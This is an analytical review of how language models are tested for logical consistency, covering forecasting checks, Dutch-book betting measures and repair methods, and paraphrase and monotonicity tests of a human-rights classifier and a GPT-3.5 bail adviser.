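They also argue that for high-stakes uses it is fair to count random variation as inconsistency. A user who asks once gets one of the varying answers and can't tell how different the next would have been. This is a reasonable view of reliability, but the cause of an inconsistency matters to anyone trying to fix it. Averaging over more answers reduces random variation, but it doesn't help when a model reliably gives different answers to different wordings of the same question.

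### The same threshold is stricter for some checks

All four checks use a threshold of 0.2, but their formulas are so different that 0.2 doesn't mean the same thing in each. The table shows how the formulas score some small inconsistencies.

| Check | Answers | Violation size | Strong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 50% and 60% | 0.10 | no |
| Paraphrase | 50%, 50%, 50% and 60% | 0.10 | no |
| Monotonicity | two neighbouring years in the wrong order | 0.05 | no |
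| Bayes' rule | 50% × 80% and 50% × 90% | 0.22 | yes |

In the last line, the model gives both events a 50% chance, so the two conditional probabilities should be equal, but they are 80% and 90%. Multiplying each by 50% gives two estimates of the chance that A and B both happen, 0.40 and 0.45. The square root of the gap between them is about 0.22. A violation counts as strong when that square root is above 0.2, which means a gap above 0.04. So two estimates of one probability can differ by 20 percentage points on the paraphrase check without a strong violation, but by only 4 points on the Bayes check.

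One reason to take the square root is that, without it, the check could never find a strong violation between two unlikely events. If both events have a 10% chance, neither product can be more than 0.1, so the violation could never exceed 0.2, the threshold for a strong one, however badly the conditional probabilities clashed. Even with the root, the check is less strict for unlikely events than for likely ones. With both events at 10%, conditional probabilities of 50% and 90% give products of 0.05 and 0.09. The violation is then exactly 0.2, which doesn't count as strong, although the two conditional answers are 40 points apart.

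Rounding also matters more for Bayes' rule. Both models tended to answer in multiples of 5%. Fluri and colleagues note that this alone could produce a violation of up to 0.05 on some checks, which they consider too small to matter. For Bayes' rule, it can be enough for a strong violation. Suppose a forecaster gives A 57% and B 53%, with 77% for B given A and 83% for A given B. These forecasts are consistent, because 57% × 77% and 53% × 83% are both about 0.44. Rounded to the nearest 5%, the products become 55% × 75% and 55% × 85%, or about 0.41 and 0.47, and the violation size is 0.23. This is an unlucky combination, and rounding can't explain the larger violations.

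The monotonicity test errs in the other direction. Suppose a model forecasts a record of 9.54 seconds in 2028 and 9.55 in 2032, but otherwise gets the order right. Two forecasts are then one place out of order, so the squares of their displacements add up to 2. Dividing by 40 gives a violation of only 0.05, even though a record time cannot rise. Moving one forecast two places gives 0.15, and only a move of three places, which gives 0.3, counts as a strong violation. Because the test considers only the order, forecasts that put the years in the same order score the same whether they have the number of people who have climbed Everest falling by one or by thousands. GPT-4's 16% is therefore the share of series with a badly scrambled order, and more of them may contain an error.

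The formula can also penalise a series that obeys the rule. For example, if a model forecasts that the record will stay the same until 2036 and then fall by 2040, the ties lower the rank correlation. With the usual treatment of ties, the violation size is about 0.15.

Readers can therefore use the failure rates to compare two models on the same check, but not to compare one check with another. The team acknowledged in an online summary that setting equivalent thresholds was a design decision, and that later work should find a principled way to do it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) called the 2023 measures "ad-hoc" and replaced them with measures that use the same unit for every check.

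### Do complex checks keep exposing stronger models?

GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5 on the simpler checks but not on the Bayes check, the most complex one. Fluri and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign that complex checks might continue to reveal errors even if models improve drastically.

The high failure rate does little to support this, because a strict threshold produces a high failure rate for any model that isn't nearly perfect. The lack of improvement is better evidence, and it also shows in the mean violation size, which doesn't depend on the threshold. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the mean at temperature 0 fell from 0.34 to 0.10 for negation, but only from 0.28 to 0.25 for Bayes' rule. The Bayes' rule measure takes a square root, which makes the change look smaller than it is. A violation size of 0.28 corresponds to a gap of about 0.08, and one of 0.25 to a gap of about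 0.06. That is still an improvement of only about a fifth, much less than on negation. But part of the progress on negation came from GPT-4's better reading, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

The sample is also small. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 had strong violations on 35 of the 51 Bayes sets and GPT-4 on 30. If we treat the sets as a random sample of all such sets and the two results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from an improvement of 28 percentage points to a deterioration of 9. The data are therefore compatible with no progress and with a fall in the rate of strong violations from 69% to about 40%. Both models answered the same sets, so a set-by-set comparison might narrow this range, but it can't be made from the published totals.

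The intervals for single failure rates are also wide. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's rate at temperature 0 could be anywhere from 45% to 71% for Bayes' rule, from 8% to 29% for monotonicity, and from 7% to 16% for negation, which has the largest sample. This assumption is questionable for Bayes' rule and monotonicity, because people and GPT-4 wrote those questions for the test rather than drawing them from a larger collection.

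Samples of this size can show that a model makes such errors at all, since a single violation of a hard rule is enough. They can also show that two models differ greatly, as with the 92 and 19 negation violations. But a difference of five sets, like the one on Bayes' rule, is too small to show whether stronger models improve on complex checks.

Later results suggest that a rule's complexity is not the deciding factor. Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed a simple negation check about as often as one on conditional probabilities. In *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), two of the newest models obeyed the law of total probability, a fairly complex rule, to within about 2 percentage points on average, on problems that supplied all the evidence in the prompt. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.1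 forecaster that could search the news still violated simple rules such as negation. Open questions about the future may be harder to answer consistently than self-contained problems, whatever the rule.

### Telling the models to be consistent

Finally, Fluri and colleagues tried to make the models more consistent by changing the prompt, as an easy substitute for training. They expected that some prompt would improve the result on any given check, but they wanted to know whether the improvement would carry over to other checks. Testers can only use a limited number of checks, so if improvements don't carry over, a model trained to pass those checks may remain inconsistent everywhere else.

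The new prompt described the task as a test of whether the model's answers to a question and its negation were consistent. The model had to write down the opposite question first, consider both while reasoning, and make sure that if it answered p, its answer to the opposite question would be 1 - p. The worked example gave a 10% chance that women would hold over half of the US Senate seats in 2035, and so a 90% chance that they would hold half or less. The model still answered the two questions in separate prompts, but it was meant to reason about the same pair each time and so reach consistent answers.

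The table shows the share of strong violations before and after the change.

| Model and temperature | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 0 | 10.9% → 2.9% | 12.5% → 17.3% | 58.8% → 68.6% |
| GPT-4, 0.5 | 8.6% → 4.6% | 14.4% → 9.6% | 74.5% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5, 0 | 52.6% → 37.1% | 30.8% → 41.3% | 68.6% → 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, 0.5 | 58.9% → 36.0% | 22.1% → 26.0% | 64.7% → 45.1% |

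Consistency on negated questions improved in all four cases. For GPT-4 at temperature 0, strong violations fell from 19 pairs to 5, probably not by chance alone. GPT-3.5 improved too, but still had strong violations on more than a third of the pairs, even though it was prompted to consider the opposite question.

The paper's main results are at temperature 0, where GPT-4's strong violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104 paraphrase sets and from 30 to 35 of 51 Bayes sets. Fluri and colleagues call this "a small bit of evidence" that improving one check doesn't necessarily improve consistency in general. The evidence is small because a change of five sets in either group could easily be chance. At temperature 0.5, GPT-4 improved on all three checks. Across the four cases, paraphrases got worse in three and Bayes' rule got better in three. These results don't establish that the prompt worsens consistency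 on other checks, but they also don't show the reliable, general improvement that the testers had hoped for.

They tried a similar approach for paraphrases. The model had to reduce each question to a short standard version and answer that instead, so that all four wordings would lead to the same question. This didn't lower GPT-4's rate, which went from 12.5% to 14.4% at temperature 0 and stayed at 14.4% at temperature 0.5. One reason was that the model didn't always arrive at the same standard version. A question has one negation but many possible paraphrases, which may make this check harder to prompt for. The testers thought a better prompt probably exists.

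Later attempts that went beyond prompting had the same problem. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, but this did not reliably improve results on the others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast better made it more consistent on most checks but less consistent on negation.

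## Scoring forecasts by the bets they would lose

Paleka and colleagues score every check in money instead of using the separate formulas of 2023. The score is the amount someone could be certain of winning by betting against a model's forecasts.

### Why inconsistent forecasts lose money

A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance should consider 50 cents a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a model gives the event 50% and its negation 60%, a bettor can sell the model a ticket on each for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor hands back $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. If the forecasts added up to less than 100%, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

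The same method works on the World Cup forecasts, which give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. The bettor buys the group-stage ticket for 40 cents and sells the winner's ticket for 50, keeping the 10-cent difference. If Argentina wins the cup, the two payouts cancel out. If it survives the group stage but loses later, the bettor also collects a dollar on the group-stage ticket. If it goes out in the group stage, neither ticket pays. The bettor therefore gains at least 10 cents in every case.

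A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that, for a finite collection of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the forecasts are incoherent, meaning that they break the laws of probability. The bets are imaginary, and they can also cover conditional forecasts if the parties cancel a bet when its condition isn't met.

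But if the prices stay fixed, the bettor can repeat a winning trade forever, so even the smallest inconsistency yields unlimited profit. A useful measure has to limit the betting, and the choice of limit affects which inconsistencies look serious.

### Letting the price move

Paleka and colleagues let the price change as the bettor trades, using the logarithmic market maker from prediction markets. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ - log p if the event happens, and log(1 - p′) - log(1 - p) if it doesn't. The bettor keeps trading until the prices are consistent and no sure profit is left.

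Suppose a model gives an event the probability a and its negation the probability b. The bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 - p, and earns:

if the event happens: log(p / a) + log(p / (1 - b))

if it doesn't: log((1 - p) / (1 - a)) + log((1 - p) / b)

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, and it is largest when they are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives:

V = -2 log( √(a(1 - b)) + √((1 - a)b) )

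For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. For 0.89 and 0.01, the square roots are about 0.939 and 0.033, so V is about 0.06. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and the 2023 formula scores them the same, but the second pair is almost six times as bad by the betting measure. In that pair, the forecast of 0.89 implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the forecast for the negation is only 1%. In the first pair, the two figures are 50% and 60%, a much milder disagreement.

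On every check, a set of forecasts fails if V is at least 0.01. This is roughly the profit a bettor could make from someone who gives the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

### Ten checks on 2024 models

The benchmark applies ten rules to yes-or-no questions:

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 |
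| Paraphrase | Pr(A) = Pr(A in other words) |
| Consequence | Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), if A implies B |
| And | Pr(A and B) is no higher than Pr(A) or Pr(B), and no lower than Pr(A) + Pr(B) - 1 |
| Or | Pr(A or B) is no lower than Pr(A) or Pr(B), and no higher than their sum |
| And-or | Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) |
| But | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B but not A) |
| Conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) |
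| Double conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given A and B) = Pr(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | Pr(A) = Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) + Pr(A given not B) × Pr(not B) |

The scores share a unit but aren't perfectly comparable, since a bettor has more to trade against in a set of four forecasts than in a pair. For one model, Paleka and colleagues also published scaled scores, whose averages match the profit divided by the number of forecasts. Scaling lowers that model's failure rate on the expected-evidence check from 35% to 23%.

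To compare consistency with accuracy, the testers needed questions that were still open when the models' training data ended but had since resolved. They took 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and had language models write 2,621 more from news articles of July and August 2024. News articles mostly cover things that happened, so questions based on them tend to resolve as yes. To counter this, the testers had GPT-4o change details, for example turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. A model with web access supplied the outcomes, and its error rate was below 5% in the team's tests.

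GPT-4o then combined the questions into sets. It scored how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid linking unrelated subjects, such as by asking about the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A further call rejected sets with faulty logic. The instructions for that call include an example in which at least half of the world's people live in Asia in 2050. It doesn't follow that Asia has at least 3 billion residents, because that also depends on the size of the world's population.

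Automatic verification makes thousands of sets feasible, but it can miss ambiguities like the one in the Cavendish pair. One of the team's published questions is whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed criteria accept a landing up to the end of December 2030.

The models were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, all from 2024 and now outdated. Most of them answered 5,000 sets each, without access to a search engine. The next table shows how often o1-mini failed each check, and how closely inconsistency on that check correlated with inaccuracy across the models. The measure of inaccuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A positive correlation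 means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, platform questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | -0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | -0.24 |
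| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | -0.11 |
| All checks | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the two conditional checks, because 50% × 50% is 25%, and the "but" check, because 50% + 50% is 100%. On the news questions, those three checks have the highest correlations with accuracy. On the platform questions, the two conditional checks again have the highest correlations, though the "but" check does not correlate well. A check may be a better indicator of accuracy when a model can't pass it by staying close to 50%.

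These correlations are based on at most 14 forecasters, several of which are the same model with a different prompt. Even if all 14 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.76 to 0.97 for the highest figure, 0.92, and from -0.75 to 0.21 for the lowest, -0.36. The negative result for negation may therefore be due to chance. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Error rates on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. A second measure in the same paper, which expresses inconsistency in standard deviations, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. A user cannot tell from any of these figures whether a particular forecast is right.

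Paleka and colleagues also built 3,000 sets from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation pairs and 66% of the conditional sets.

### Repairing forecasts by betting them against each other

The calculation that finds the bettor's profit also produces a consistent set of prices. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, those prices are about 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues used these prices to build ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects another model's forecasts. Given a question, it writes related questions, collects the model's forecasts for all of them and returns the corrected forecast for the original question.

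One round of correction doesn't guarantee consistency, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose a model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase 60% and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. The program averages neighbouring forecasts and returns about 55% for the first question and 65% for the second, which are still 10 points apart. Repeating the process on the corrected forecasts brings them closer together, but the cost grows quickly. Covering all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question for one round, costing about 2 cents, and four rounds would cost around $2,500 per question.

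The team therefore tried only a few checks, using GPT-4o-mini as the base model. The table shows the bettor's average profit on the news questions after four rounds.

| Corrected for | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
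| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Every correction improved results on the checks it targeted, but the effect on other checks varied. Correcting for negation more than doubled the profit on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. One would expect this if averaging a question with its negation pulled the forecasts towards 50%.

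Correcting for expected evidence went better, lowering the average profit on all ten checks and slightly improving the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues don't regard this as clear evidence. They suggest comparing the method with a model that simply considers the related questions before answering, which would show whether the betting itself helps or only the extra questions do.

A correction with a guaranteed profit can still reduce accuracy, because the guarantee applies to the combined logarithmic score of a whole set of forecasts, and ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one forecast from each set.

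ArbitrageForecaster also uses only the numbers, whereas Yuan and colleagues use the reasoning behind the forecasts. Their forecaster first answers a cluster of related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and by at least 5%, then examines its reasoning to reconcile any conflicting answers. They report that this significantly improves both consistency and accuracy. The reasoning can show that one forecast rests on better evidence than another, which a bettor cannot tell from prices alone.

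### One calculation for all the events

Checking rules one at a time can miss a conflict that involves many forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) looks for the best Dutch book against all of a model's forecasts at once, with prices fixed and the total stake limited to one unit.

Their method first lists the possible outcomes in enough detail to settle every event. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, negative for a bet against it, and the guaranteed profit is:

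the maximum over b, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ - pᵢ)

This is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The result is also the smallest margin within which one can adjust each forecast to make the whole set coherent.

Their worked example concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. A model gave the return a 0.4000 chance of being between -1 and 0, a 0.3833 chance of being between 0 and 1, and a 0.8167 chance of being between -1 and 1. The first two forecasts should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor makes a third of the 0.0334 difference, or about 0.011. Raising the first two forecasts by that amount and lowering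 the third by the same amount would make them consistent.

This measure gives 0.05 both for a negation pair of 0.5 and 0.6 and for one of 0.89 and 0.01, so unlike the 2024 measure, it isn't more sensitive to forecasts near 0 and 1. Both measure profit, but under different betting terms, so figures from the two studies aren't comparable.

### A large spread in coherence and a small one in accuracy

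Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. Four ranges of return combine into 14 events, and the models answered a separate question about each event in a new session. The questions covered 100 combinations of stock and date from August to December 2025. Of the study's 365,100 answers, 345,500 come from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was used for all the detailed experiments. The other 14 models, which include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each basic question once.

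GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. Making its forecasts coherent would have meant changing at least one of them by 20 percentage points on average. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

Profits therefore differed by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The difficulty of predicting next-day returns explains much of this narrow range. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who ignored the history and used the standard frequencies would score about 0.205. Squaring also makes errors look small, since a forecast that is 20 percentage points off adds only 0.04 to the expected squared error for that event.

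The two rankings still mostly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is good evidence that the more coherent models were also more accurate on this task. However, several models' training data extend beyond the test period, so their accuracy may partly reflect memorized returns. GPT-OSS-120B is an exception because it came out before the test period.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single trading day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times its figure for the next day.

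### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Questions that linked two stocks or two days made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Adding 16 events about two stocks together raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than doubling it. Part of such a rise is automatic, because an extra event can give the bettor new opportunities but can't remove any. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were connected. The more closely connected sets had a higher profit, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

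Adding a short, irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast had a larger effect, in some cases increasing the profit about tenfold. Notes that made the forecasts less coherent included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and one saying that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and another giving a gut feeling of 70%. This may be because a figure of 70% pulls the forecasts for an event and for its negation in the same direction, when one should fall as the other rises.

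Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. Averaging the runs helped only slightly, but putting all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the profit. The model can make these forecasts consistent when the questions appear together, but people who ask one question at a time don't get that benefit.

Andrews and Sarkar tested only stock returns, and they haven't shown that the models would rank in the same order with different prompts.

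### Training against the bettor

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the bettor's profit as a training signal. Dragonevskiy (2026) tried this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Training penalised the model for the profit a bettor could make from negated statements and from the same question in different formats. The median profit on negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs failed, either by giving every statement a probability of 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

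Adding a reward for accuracy on statements of known truth made eight of ten runs stable, with a median profit of 0.0015 and slightly better factual accuracy than ordinary training. The accuracy reward alone more than halved the profit on negation, so the betting penalty was not the only cause of the improvement. The same settings were less stable on a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Even before training, that model had very low incoherence and almost total confidence in most of its answers, so its low score was partly a result of overconfidence.

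### Forecasters as good as the best people

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published consistency test of a forecasting system that rivals the best human forecasters. It is unclear whether such a system exists. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system scored better on average than superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on one benchmark, but did worse than market prices on a harder one. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, warns against trusting those based on questions that were already resolved, because information about the outcome can leak into a system's research.

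Live tournaments avoid that problem. In early 2026, Metaculus ran one with 173 bots and 297 scored questions to compare bots with the best human forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the very best people were still ahead of the top AI systems, but parity was likely within about six months. Testers would have to add logically related questions to run a Dutch-book test on these systems, because a tournament list of separate events gives a bettor few inconsistencies to exploit.

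## Legal judgments by language models

Unlike a forecast, which can be graded once its date has passed, a prediction about a jailed suspect can't be checked, because nobody learns what the suspect would have done if released. Judges release the people they consider safe, so scoring a model only on released suspects misses any errors about the others. Even a known outcome is weak evidence of whether the prediction was good, since a suspect who was very unlikely to flee may still do so.

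Judges who accept the same facts can weigh a suspect's freedom against public safety differently, so some cases may have no single correct answer. Consistency checks can still work on these cases. If a rule holds in every answer key that a reasonable judge, strict or lenient, might write for a set of bail cases, then a model that breaks the rule matches none of those keys.

Fluri and colleagues tested two legal models in this way, a small classifier for human-rights cases and GPT-3.5-turbo as an adviser on bail.

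### Rewording one fact in a human-rights case

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. National courts have already heard these cases, so when the Court finds a violation, it is usually disagreeing with national judges. The classifier reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the Court found a violation. It uses LEGAL-BERT, a language model from 2020 that Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues trained on legal texts.

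Each case is a list of facts. LEGAL-BERT turns every fact into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An *attention layer* then gives each fact a weight and combines the vectors into a weighted average, from which a final layer calculates a probability. In simplified form:

Pr(violation) = g(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)

Here v₁, v₂, … are the vectors, w₁, w₂, … are the weights, which add up to 1, and g is the final layer. Changing the vector of a fact with a weight of 0.5 moves the average fifty times as far as making the same change to the vector of a fact with a weight of 0.01, so the weights show roughly which fact matters most to the prediction.

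The testers ran two experiments on 500 cases. In the black-box experiment, they picked ten facts at random from each case, leaving out very short facts, which are hard to paraphrase, and the opening fact, which is much the same in every case. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write three paraphrases of each fact, then replaced one fact at a time, which gave 30 altered versions of every case. In the *white-box* experiment, they also used the internal workings of the model being tested. They looked at its attention weights and paraphrased only the fact with the highest weight, again in three ways.

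Random paraphrases rarely changed the prediction, and only when the original probability was close to 50%, where a tiny shift is enough. Paraphrasing the most heavily weighted fact had a much larger effect. Half of the "no violation" predictions became "violation", while only 7% changed in the other direction.

Fluri and colleagues see this as a strong bias towards predicting violations, and the classifier's accuracy figures support that interpretation. The classifier agrees with the Court in 82% of test cases. Its published error rates imply that it predicts a violation in about 75% of cases, while the Court found one in about 66%. They also imply that about 82% of its "no violation" predictions are correct. Out of every 100 such predictions, then, about 18 are wrong, so if 50 flip, at least 32 of those flips turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. This assumes that the 500 cases resemble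 the whole test set.

The result also depends on whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. The testers reviewed them by hand, but the paraphrases in their published example change some details. In the original fact, an applicant inherited shares of "several plots of land" in another village. One paraphrase changes this to "numerous land plots", and another to "a few different plots" in another town. A court would probably ignore such differences, but they matter more in the white-box experiment, where every paraphrase replaces the most influential fact and any lost detail could justify a different prediction. Still, such small changes are unlikely to explain why half of the "no violation" predictions flipped.

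In an online summary, Fluri and colleagues caution that results from this older type of model may not apply to models such as GPT-4. The white-box method also requires access to attention weights, which developers' websites and programming interfaces don't normally reveal, so people who can reach a model only in those ways can't use it.

### Better off with a worse record

For the bail experiment, the testers used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They told GPT-3.5-turbo that it was an expert legal assistant for a judge. They gave it the defendant's sex and age, the current charge and whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of prior convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges. Then they asked whether the person should be released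 on bail. The model was supposed to reason first and finish with YES or NO, but it sometimes gave neither answer, and the testers counted those replies as undecided.

The test used ten altered versions of each of 1,560 suspects, five with a worse record and five with a better one. Each version changed one or two items: the charge, the number of prior crimes, or either of the juvenile counts. Sex and age stayed the same. The rule is that a worse record must not lead to a more favourable decision.

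| Temperature | Suspects with a violation | Worse record turned refusal into bail | Better record turned bail into refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 (5%) | 3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 21 (1.35%) | 1 | 1 |

The paper's appendix shows that the 78 violations cover any move in the wrong direction, including moves to or from "undecided", although the main text describes them as cases in which a worse record changed a refusal. Only ten suspects had a complete reversal between bail and refusal, and only three of those went from a refusal to bail because their record got worse. The other 68 violations depend on treating "undecided" as halfway between yes and no, which is debatable, since a model that leaves the decision to the judge isn't necessarily leaning towards release. Counting only the complete reversals, the rate of clear errors at temperature 0 is about 0.6%.

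Fluri and colleagues argue that, in real use, even one defendant who would be better off having committed more crimes is unacceptable. That is a reasonable standard for a court, and it doesn't depend on exactly how often this happens.

They attribute the low rate to how little information the prompt contains. With only a few facts about each suspect, the model can apply a simple rule, such as refusing bail above a certain number of convictions. A simple rule produces mostly consistent answers, whether or not the rule is legally right.

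The form of the answers probably contributes too. A forecast can be any percentage, so even a small inconsistency is visible, but a bail answer is only YES or NO. If adding a felony raised the model's inclination to grant bail from 10% to 40%, it would still answer NO both times, and the check would find nothing. In their online summary, Fluri and colleagues say that a wide range of likely answers is one reason inconsistencies are easier to find in chess and forecasting.

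The comparisons were also less informative than they appear, because only some of the altered records can reveal a violation for a given suspect. If the model refuses bail to the original suspect, only the five worse records can reveal one, since either answer is acceptable for a better record. A model that refused bail to everyone would therefore pass the test. If the model grants bail to the original suspect, only the five better records can reveal a violation.

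### Whether more crimes can be a reason for bail

Christakis and colleagues (2022) had already applied ordering rules to criminal records in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. They also used the COMPAS data, but their rules concerned the risk of reoffending. The predicted risk should not fall when a person's number of felonies, misdemeanours or prior offences rises, or rise when that number falls.

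Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead because they were not certain that this rule always holds. They considered it improbable but conceivable that, beyond some number of crimes, one more would make a person less likely to reoffend. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo about reoffending within two years and found similar inconsistencies.

Data on past offenders can show risk falling as the number of offences rises, even when the true risk doesn't fall. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) explains that each further offence tends to add less risk than the one before, and very few people have extremely long records. Among people with the longest records, the true rise in risk is therefore small and the sample is thin, so chance can easily produce an apparent fall. A model trained on the data may learn this false pattern and treat the person with the longer record as safer. The paper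 recommends designing models so that the predicted risk never falls as offences increase.

Bail decisions involve more than the risk of reoffending. Under US federal law, for example, judges consider whether a defendant is likely to flee or to endanger others. They look at the charge, the evidence and the person's history, including past convictions, family ties, work and attendance at earlier hearings. A longer criminal record normally counts against release on both grounds.

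A defendant with four convictions who attended every hearing could be an exception, because a first-time defendant cannot offer the same evidence of reliability. But that evidence comes from the attendance, not the convictions, and the prompt in the experiment did not mention attendance. The prompt also included an instruction to reason only from the information provided, so the model had no basis for assuming that a suspect with more convictions had a good attendance record.

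The wording also matters, because the prompt asked whether the person *should* be released, which brings in fairness. Even if people with six convictions turned out to be slightly safer than people with five, few judges would want to explain that they released someone because of a sixth conviction. One can object that bail isn't a reward or a punishment, because the court has not yet convicted the suspect of the current charge. A judge who cares only about risk would follow the evidence, so for that judge the bail rule is no more certain than the rule about reoffending.

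Changing the charge is a more doubtful test than adding a conviction, because it compares two different crimes and the tester needs to know which should count more heavily. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* treats such comparisons between factors as a separate property, *pairwise monotonicity*. Replacing a small theft with a murder, an example from Fluri and colleagues, plainly makes a case worse. But a felony isn't always more alarming than a misdemeanour. A judge concerned about danger could reasonably release someone accused of a large felony fraud and detain someone accused of a misdemeanour assault on a partner.

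The check is therefore close to a hard one when the only change is an extra conviction, and softer when the charge changes. The published results don't show how many of the 78 violations come from each kind of change.

### Comparing decisions instead of judging them

Fluri and colleagues see legal decisions as practice for harder moral questions. People's moral intuitions fit the world they live in, so people might lose confidence in their sense of what is right if that world changed drastically. The team argues that simple moral rules "generalize much further" when testers use them to compare decisions than to judge a single one.

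A tester judging a single bail decision has to weigh every relevant factor and decide how much risk is acceptable, but a tester comparing decisions about two suspects who differ in one respect only has to know whether that difference counts for or against release. A strict judge and a lenient judge may disagree about nearly every borderline suspect and still agree that another burglary conviction doesn't help the case for release.

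This works only if the factor counts in the same direction whatever the other facts are, which isn't true of every factor. Drunkenness, for example, can count in a defendant's favour when the crime requires careful planning and against the defendant when the charge is dangerous driving. A tester who overlooked this would report errors where there are none. In moral philosophy, *particularists* hold that few features of an action always count the same way.

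The bail experiment is also weak support for a claim about unfamiliar situations, because bail decisions are familiar. Courts have long used criminal records, and almost everyone knows that a conviction counts against the defendant. In a drastically changed world, people might be unsure which way a conviction should count. The comparison would still require less moral knowledge than a full judgment, but the tester might lack even that much.

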